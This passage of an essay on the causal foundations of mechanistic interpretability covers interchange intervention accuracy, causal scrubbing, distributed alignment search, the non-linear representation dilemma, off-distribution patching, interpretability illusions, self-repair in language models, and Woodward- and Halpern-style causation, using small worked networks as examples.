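The algorithm describes the network only for activations that some input could produce. Setting h₁ to 300 in the base run, a value no input could produce, gives y = 299 − 0.99 × 301 = 1.01, so the network outputs "different" even though both pairs now count as mismatched.

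### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a poor IIA. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe another circuit for the equality task, in which D₁ checks whether the first pair matches, D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. This circuit is always right, but the hypothesis that D₁ plays the role of B₁ has a low IIA, because swapping D₁ never changes the circuit's output, while the algorithm's answer changes whenever the two inputs differ in B₁. With random inputs this happens half the time, so the IIA is 50%, no better than guessing.

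IIA is an average over swaps, so it depends on which swaps the researcher makes. Asiaee points out that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 is a much milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5. The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of swaps. By a standard bound that Asiaee uses, it takes about 18,400 swaps to guarantee an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence, but evaluations often use only a few thousand.

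### Causal scrubbing

In 2022 Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test, causal scrubbing. Unlike interchange interventions, which include changes that should alter the network's answer, scrubbing makes only changes that should not matter if the hypothesis about what each activation carries is correct. Researchers replace each activation with its value on another input for which the information it supposedly carries is the same. If an activation is irrelevant under the hypothesis, they replace it with its value on a random input. They make these replacements throughout the network at once and measure how much of its performance remains.

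If the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ in the equality network carry only whether the first pair matches, a researcher running the network on (0,0,1,0) may replace both units' values with those from a run on (1,1,0,1), where the first pair also matches. Both units are zero in both runs, so the answer stays "different". Replacements of this kind never change an answer, so accuracy stays at 100%. If the hypothesis is instead that the two units carry only the value of x₁, the researcher may take their values from a run on (0,1,0,0), where x₁ is also 0. But h₂ is 1 in that run, and the network wrongly answers "same". Over random inputs, replacements allowed by this second hypothesis reduce accuracy to 50%.

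Scrubbing is good at detecting when a hypothesis leaves something out, but it can't detect when one includes too much. For example, if a hypothesis says that every activation carries the entire input, each activation can only be replaced with itself, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues also note that scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose the replacement inputs and never intervenes on it, so it doesn't show whether changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

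### Variables that no neuron carries alone

In the handmade network, two units are dedicated to B₁. Trained networks seldom separate variables so neatly. Suppose two neurons have the values 3 and 1, and later layers use their sum for one purpose and their difference for another. Copying either neuron's value from another run would change both the sum and the difference. If both neurons are 5 in the other run, importing its sum of 10 while keeping the original difference of 2 requires setting the neurons to 6 and 4. The sum and the difference are another pair of axes for the same space, rotated by 45 degrees.

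Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such axes by training:

1. Choose a variable of the algorithm, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions in which to look for the variable.
2. Multiply the layer's activations h by an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates them, for both the base and the source input: r = Qh.
3. Replace the first k entries of the base input's r with those of the source, rotate back with h′ = Qᵀr′, and run the rest of the network.
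4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching swap, and adjust Q by gradient descent to reduce the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.

The researcher then measures IIA on inputs not used in the training. *Finding Alignments* applied the method to a network that had learned hierarchical equality from examples. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that treating groups of whole neurons as B₁ and B₂ did not work, but rotating a hidden layer revealed both variables.

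Most later work also uses linear alignment maps. A common argument for them is that later layers can easily use information that lies along a direction in activation space, since those layers begin by taking weighted sums. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and some networks represent information nonlinearly. For example, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store a symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no similar case in a pretrained large language model.

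### Matching any network to any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that, for interchange interventions, every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
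- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input disappears along the way.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are not demanding. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, ignoring numerical rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

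Roughly, the theorem holds because, when each input has a unique activation, a flexible enough map can recover the whole input from the activation and compute any variable from it. After a swap, the map can then produce an activation that leads to the required output. The circuit with D₁ and D₂ is a small example. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. This map is invertible, though not linear. On the input (0,0,1,0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0. Changing B₁ to "mismatch" while keeping B₂ fixed means setting D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, and the circuit then outputs "same", as the algorithm does. Every such swap succeeds because the map computes the new answer and writes it into D₂. The IIA therefore rises from 50% to 100%, although nothing in the circuit checks the second pair separately.

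An existence proof might not matter if nobody could find the maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained invertible neural networks to serve as the non-linear maps. They first studied small networks on hierarchical equality. The IIA for B₁ and B₂ dropped sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, so where the network appeared to store these variables depended on the type of map. Even in networks with random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%.

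They then tested the indirect object task, using an algorithm whose one inner variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The networks were Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Before any training, when the models could not do the task, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet the algorithm could still be aligned with them. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

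| | Linear map | Non-linear map (8 layers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 410-million model before training | Well short of a perfect match | About 100% |
| During training | Rises roughly with the model's own accuracy | About 100% throughout |
| After training | Close to a perfect match | About 100% |

The results with linear maps look far more sensible, and Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to trust them but can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. The dilemma in the paper's title is that restricting the maps to linear ones may miss variables the network uses, but without the restriction a perfect IIA is no evidence that the network carries out the algorithm. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes earlier. A powerful enough probe can learn a property by itself instead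 of finding it in the network, and they never settled how complex a probe should be.

Flexible maps sometimes failed. IIA stayed near 50% with every type of map for an algorithm that first copies one of the four items and then computes the answer in a single step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the hidden layers seem to contain the item's identity.

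A related problem is non-identifiability, which means that the evidence does not single out one explanation. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can fit the same network. This is harmless when the algorithms describe the same process in different levels of detail. For example, "Check the first pair, then do the rest in one step" is a coarser description that also fits the handmade equality network. But the algorithms can be incompatible if the alignment map is unrestricted, and then non-identifiability is a problem.

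### Whether the explanation holds for new inputs

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the definition. They see nothing wrong with even the strangest alignment map on what they call a minimal interventionist picture. A researcher can use the map to work out how to change the network so that it behaves as the algorithm would, and to change one variable while leaving the others alone. They conclude that the network implements the algorithm, but that not every true claim of this kind explains much.

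Geiger, Harding and Icard think such a claim may have no bearing on new cases. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows pointing up and down. Researchers similarly test a language model on a small sample of inputs and want to know what it will do on others, or after further training. An alignment map that uses variables foreign to how the network works will be of little use for predicting this. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite 2025 work in which Jing Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used them to predict a model's behavior on variants of a task where other prediction methods could fail. For instance, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two numbers might be given prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

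Woodward's theory already supports this reply, though Geiger, Harding and Icard present generalization as a requirement beyond interventionism. Woodward grades explanations by invariance, the range of changes under which a relationship continues to hold. A network's input is one of the variables in its causal model, so presenting a new input is an intervention. An alignment map that works only for the names in its training data is like the rule for plant growth that fails when someone uses a lot of water. Further training is a different sort of change because it alters the network's equations. Woodward would count it as a change in background conditions, and an explanation that still held afterward would be even more invariant.

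The experiments partly support the reply. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on the indirect object task with one set of names and tested it with another, the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading word order from the model's activations. But in their main experiments the maps worked on inputs that were absent from the training data, including in networks with random weights. So the usual practice of setting aside some inputs for testing is too weak if those inputs closely resemble the rest. A better test would use names, wordings or objects that were not in the map's training data. It would also repeat the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network, because an equally high score there would show that the algorithm came from the map.

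## Whether changes to activations count as interventions in Woodward's sense

Patching, ablation and interchange interventions all overwrite activations while a network runs. If overwriting an activation is an intervention in Woodward's sense, a resulting change in the output shows that the activation is a cause of the output. Whether the overwriting counts as such an intervention depends on what the researcher claims to have changed.

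### Overwriting a neuron and changing a concept

Suppose a researcher sets one neuron to a new value and lets the later layers recompute. M1 holds because the neuron's value no longer depends on the earlier layers. M2 holds because the overwriting code changes nothing else that affects the output. M4 holds because every component that the neuron does not feed into keeps its value.

M3 needs a little more care in activation patching, because the new value comes from a second prompt that the researcher wrote to match the first. The first prompt therefore influences both the new value and, through the other neurons, the output. In a drug trial, a common cause like this could produce a correlation without causation. That can't happen here, because the researcher runs the network on the same prompt with and without the patch, and the patch is the only difference between the two runs.

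Adding a steering vector fails M1 because the activation still depends partly on the earlier layers. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call changes of this kind soft interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is an experiment in which people receive random amounts of money on top of their existing income. Soft interventions can still reveal causes, and comparing two runs on the same prompt works as well for them as for interventions that satisfy M1.

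Claims about concepts are harder to support. To study gender bias, Vig and colleagues gave neurons the values they take for "man" while the prompt contained "nurse". But only one of these words names an occupation, and a neuron may respond to that difference too. If so, the patch affects the output by a route that bypasses gender, which violates M2 as the placebo effect does. Researchers therefore prefer pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect, though this controls only for differences that someone has thought of.

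### Off-distribution states

An overwritten activation may also have no clear meaning. In the handmade network for the hierarchical equality task, h₁ is 1 when the first item of the first pair is larger, h₂ is 1 when the second item is larger, and both are 0 when the pair matches. No input makes both units 1. Suppose the alignment map translates h₁ = h₂ as "match", which is correct for every input. If a researcher sets both units to 1 while the second pair matches, the map gives two matches, so the algorithm outputs "same". But the network outputs 2 − 0.99 × 2 = 0.02, which means "different".

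A map that assigns "match" only when both units are 0 would get this case right. The two maps agree on every state that an input can produce, so we cannot determine what the state (1, 1) means from ordinary inputs.

Ablation has a related problem. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 is meant to remove the information about the first pair, but this network then responds as if the first pair matched. Replacing the two units with their averages over random inputs, 0.25 each, doesn't remove the information either. The network then responds as if the first pair didn't match, with an output of 0.005 ("different") when the second pair matches and 0 ("same") when it doesn't. Setting the units to 0 makes the network wrong on the half of random inputs where the first pair doesn't match, and using the averages makes it wrong on the other half.

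Woodward distinguishes setting interventions from possible ones. If the claim is only about the units, setting both to 1 is possible even in the stricter sense, because the network's equations determine what follows. But it is not a possible intervention on whether the first pair matches, because it would correspond to a pair in which each item is larger than the other. Nobody has a coherent idea of such a pair, just as nobody has a coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten.

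Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions commonly produce off-distribution states. Suppose that ordinary inputs produce activations that fill a disc of radius r centered on the origin. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), the patched point is (r, r), which lies outside the disc, r√2 from its center. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes that such patching can never leave are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, since only in such a box can each coordinate take any of its values regardless of the others.

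They also measured three methods on language models of the Llama family: adding the average difference between two sets of activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of distributed alignment search (DAS). For each method, they calculated how far, on average, the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. The distances were larger for all three methods than when they compared natural activations with each other.

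Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer's weights multiply a change to zero, the change cannot affect the output. Harmful departures activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues describe a network that answers A if any of three hidden units is active and B otherwise. The units are (0.25, 0, 0) or (0, 0.5, 0) on ordinary A inputs and all zero on B inputs. Suppose a researcher takes the average difference between A and B activations at the previous layer and adds it to that layer's activations for one of the B inputs. The hidden units become (0, 0, 0.5), and the answer changes to A, as the researcher hoped, but through a unit that no ordinary input activates. In an extended version of the network, the same change can produce a third answer, C, in contexts that would not ordinarily lead to C.

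This matters if the goal is to explain how the network recognizes A, because the explanation is wrong, but not if the goal is only to make the network answer A. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. On synthetic data, a version trained on this penalty alone cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while interchange intervention accuracy stayed above 99%. Alignments with smaller distances also tended to work better on classes they had not been trained on. However, even a small departure from natural activations can activate an unused unit.

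### Directions that a network does not normally use

DAS searches for a direction that has the desired effect when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the search can succeed for the wrong reason. They describe a network with one input x, three hidden units h = (x, 0, x), and output y = 2h₂ + h₃, so y = x. The input reaches the output only through h₃. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, meaning it has the same value on every input.

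Suppose we patch the sum h₁ + h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1, keeping the difference h₁ − h₂ at 1. The sum rises from 1 to 5, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x itself. The sum differed between the two runs because of the disconnected unit, h₁, but the patch changed the output through the dormant unit, h₂.

GPT-2 small allows many such combinations because each of its MLPs has 3,072 hidden activations that feed into only 768 outputs, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions disconnected. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first in the indirect object task.

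| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | After removing the disconnected part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% (a slight improvement) | |
| Direction that DAS found in this MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Direction that DAS found in the running sum after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% |

Most of the effect of the direction in the MLP comes from its disconnected part, but this is not true of the direction in the running sum. Makelov and colleagues also show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant direction, which would explain why researchers can edit facts in layers where causal tracing does not locate them.

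Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They applied the same test to h₃, the unit that does carry the signal, and its direction also counted as illusory. This direction has a disconnected part too, because lowering h₂ by 1 and raising h₃ by 2 leaves y unchanged. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

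The figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the direction that the remaining part spans, which means rescaling that part to length 1. The output then reaches 5. But the same rescaling gives 5 for the illusory direction, because the output depends on only one direction in h. With either calculation, the test can't distinguish the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the axes would swap the directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

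The two groups largely agree on the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues also found the name order in the running sum, with an interchange accuracy of about 70%, but only 4% in the MLP. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, and point out that a fall in a name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as halving the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter without reversing the answer by itself.

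Wu and colleagues are right that patching the direction reveals a real causal fact, since changing the activation along it changes the output. But this does not show how the network ordinarily finds the name order, as Makelov and colleagues point out. Grant and colleagues treat the effect as another off-distribution state, because a dormant direction, by definition, does not vary on ordinary inputs.

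### Self-repair and modularity

M4 allows components downstream of an intervention to respond to it, and sometimes their response makes up for the damage. *The Hydra Effect* reports that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units during training and might have explained the resilience. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, traces self-repair partly to normalization, which rescales the running sum and can amplify what remains after an ablation. It also traces some self-repair to a few late neurons that normally counteract a head but stop when the head is ablated.

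Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups matter in the indirect object task in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing GPT-2 small's three name movers lowered the average logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact run lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers it by 0.85 when the backups are held fixed, instead of 0.28.

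Self-repair doesn't violate modularity. Ablating one head changes what later heads output, but only by changing their inputs. The weights stay the same, so each later head still computes the same function. Self-repair is a case of cancelling routes, like the gene whose backup switches on. The total effect of the name movers is small because the backup heads compensate, and holding the backups fixed reveals a larger effect. Cartwright's example of the sealed bomb isn't a problem either, because researchers can change each part of a network separately.

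To find the backups, Gong and colleagues measured how much the effect of ablating each head grew once the name movers were removed. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. A completely dormant backup has no effect in the intact network, so such methods cannot tell it from an irrelevant head.

The word "repair" may suggest too much. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the answer. Instead of just ablating these core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then fitted the contribution E of each later component to a straight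 line,

E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the core neurons and γ is the strength of the connection to them. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Components with a negative slope already oppose the core neurons in the intact network, and their opposition fades as the signal weakens. A component that switched on only after damage would instead stay flat and then rise. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at two others with a median error of 9% of its range, though another smooth curve might fit as well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads tested on the indirect object task followed the same pattern.

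This is evidence against an emergency mechanism, but modularity would hold even if there were one, because a fixed equation can include a threshold. The newer results also suggest a smaller role for normalization. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. When Gong and colleagues held normalization fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much as it otherwise did.

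An ablation can also have little effect when no other component compensates for it. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) proves for a simplified network that patching a component measures the difference between its contributions on two inputs, while ablating it measures the size of its contribution on one. Suppose two components each contribute 2 on input A and −1 on input B, and the network answers "yes" if their sum is positive. Patching either component's A value into the B run gives 2 − 1 = 1 and changes the answer from "no" to "yes". Ablating either component leaves 2 on A and −1 on B, so neither answer changes. Each component looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation, even though neither responds to the other. Both results are correct because a causal effect in Woodward's sense is a difference between two settings,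 and the two experiments compare different settings.

### What caused a single answer

Researchers may also want to know what caused one particular answer, which is a question about actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a gunman who kills a victim while a second gunman stands ready to shoot if the first does not. The first gunman caused the death, although the victim would have died anyway. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2005 that covers many such cases. Halpern later published a simpler version, in which X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if both occurred, changing X would have changed Y while some set of other variables kept their actual values, and X includes no unnecessary variables. If the second gunman is held at "does not shoot", as actually happened, the victim's death depends on the first gunman's shot.

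Freezing backup heads at their outputs from the intact run follows the same procedure. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, GPT-2's average logit difference still favored the right name by about 1.7. The name movers were therefore an actual cause of the size of the difference, but the experiment does not show that they caused it to favor the right name.

Hana Chockler and Halpern extended actual causation to measure degrees of responsibility. X's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on X. In a vote won by 6 to 5, each winning voter has a responsibility of 1. In a vote won by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before the result depended on any one voter, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. In 2021, Chockler, Daniel Kroening and Youcheng Sun applied these ideas to single decisions of image classifiers,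 covering parts of a picture to find which pixels were responsible for its label. A partly covered picture may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the problem of off-distribution states also arises for inputs.

The definition also counts too many things as causes unless something limits the alternative values. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network with x = 1, changing the dormant unit h₂ from 0 to 2 would change the output from 1 to 5. So h₂ = 0 is an actual cause of the output, even though h₂ is 0 on every input. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed ranking alternatives by how normal they are and giving less weight to causes that depend on abnormal ones. If off-distribution values count as abnormal, h₃ explains the output better than h₂.

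### Parts and wholes

Interpretability researchers often call a circuit a mechanism. Philosophers of science known as the new mechanists take a mechanism to be a set of parts whose organized activities produce some phenomenon. In 2007 one of them, Carl Craver, proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A part belongs if changing it changes the behavior of the whole, and changing the behavior of the whole changes the part. For example, damaging a rat's hippocampus makes the rat worse at navigating, and making the rat navigate a maze changes the activity of its hippocampus.

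Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the second half of the test cannot be carried out with a proper intervention. The behavior of a whole consists of the activities of its parts, so whatever changes the whole also changes some part directly, whereas M2 requires the change to reach the part by a causal path from the whole.

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich replied in 2021 that experimenters do not need to intervene on the whole. When they put a rat in a maze, they change the *input* to the mechanism and then measure a part. In the other experiment, they change the part and measure the mechanism's output. Together, the experiments are evidence that the part lies on a causal path from input to output.

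This reply seems right, and it suits neural networks well. Changing a name in the prompt and patching a head are both ordinary interventions, the first on the input and the second on a part. But passing both tests isn't enough to make something part of a mechanism. In the toy network, changing x changes the sum h₁ + h₂, and changing that sum changes the output. Yet no signal passes from input to output through the sum, because the input affects the sum through h₁, while the sum affects the output through h₂.

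To call a circuit a mechanism, researchers therefore need to show that the change the input produces in a component is the change that affects the output. One check is to copy the component's entire activation from another run instead of a single direction within it. Copying both h₁ and h₂ from the run with x = 5 into the run with x = 1 gives h = (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.
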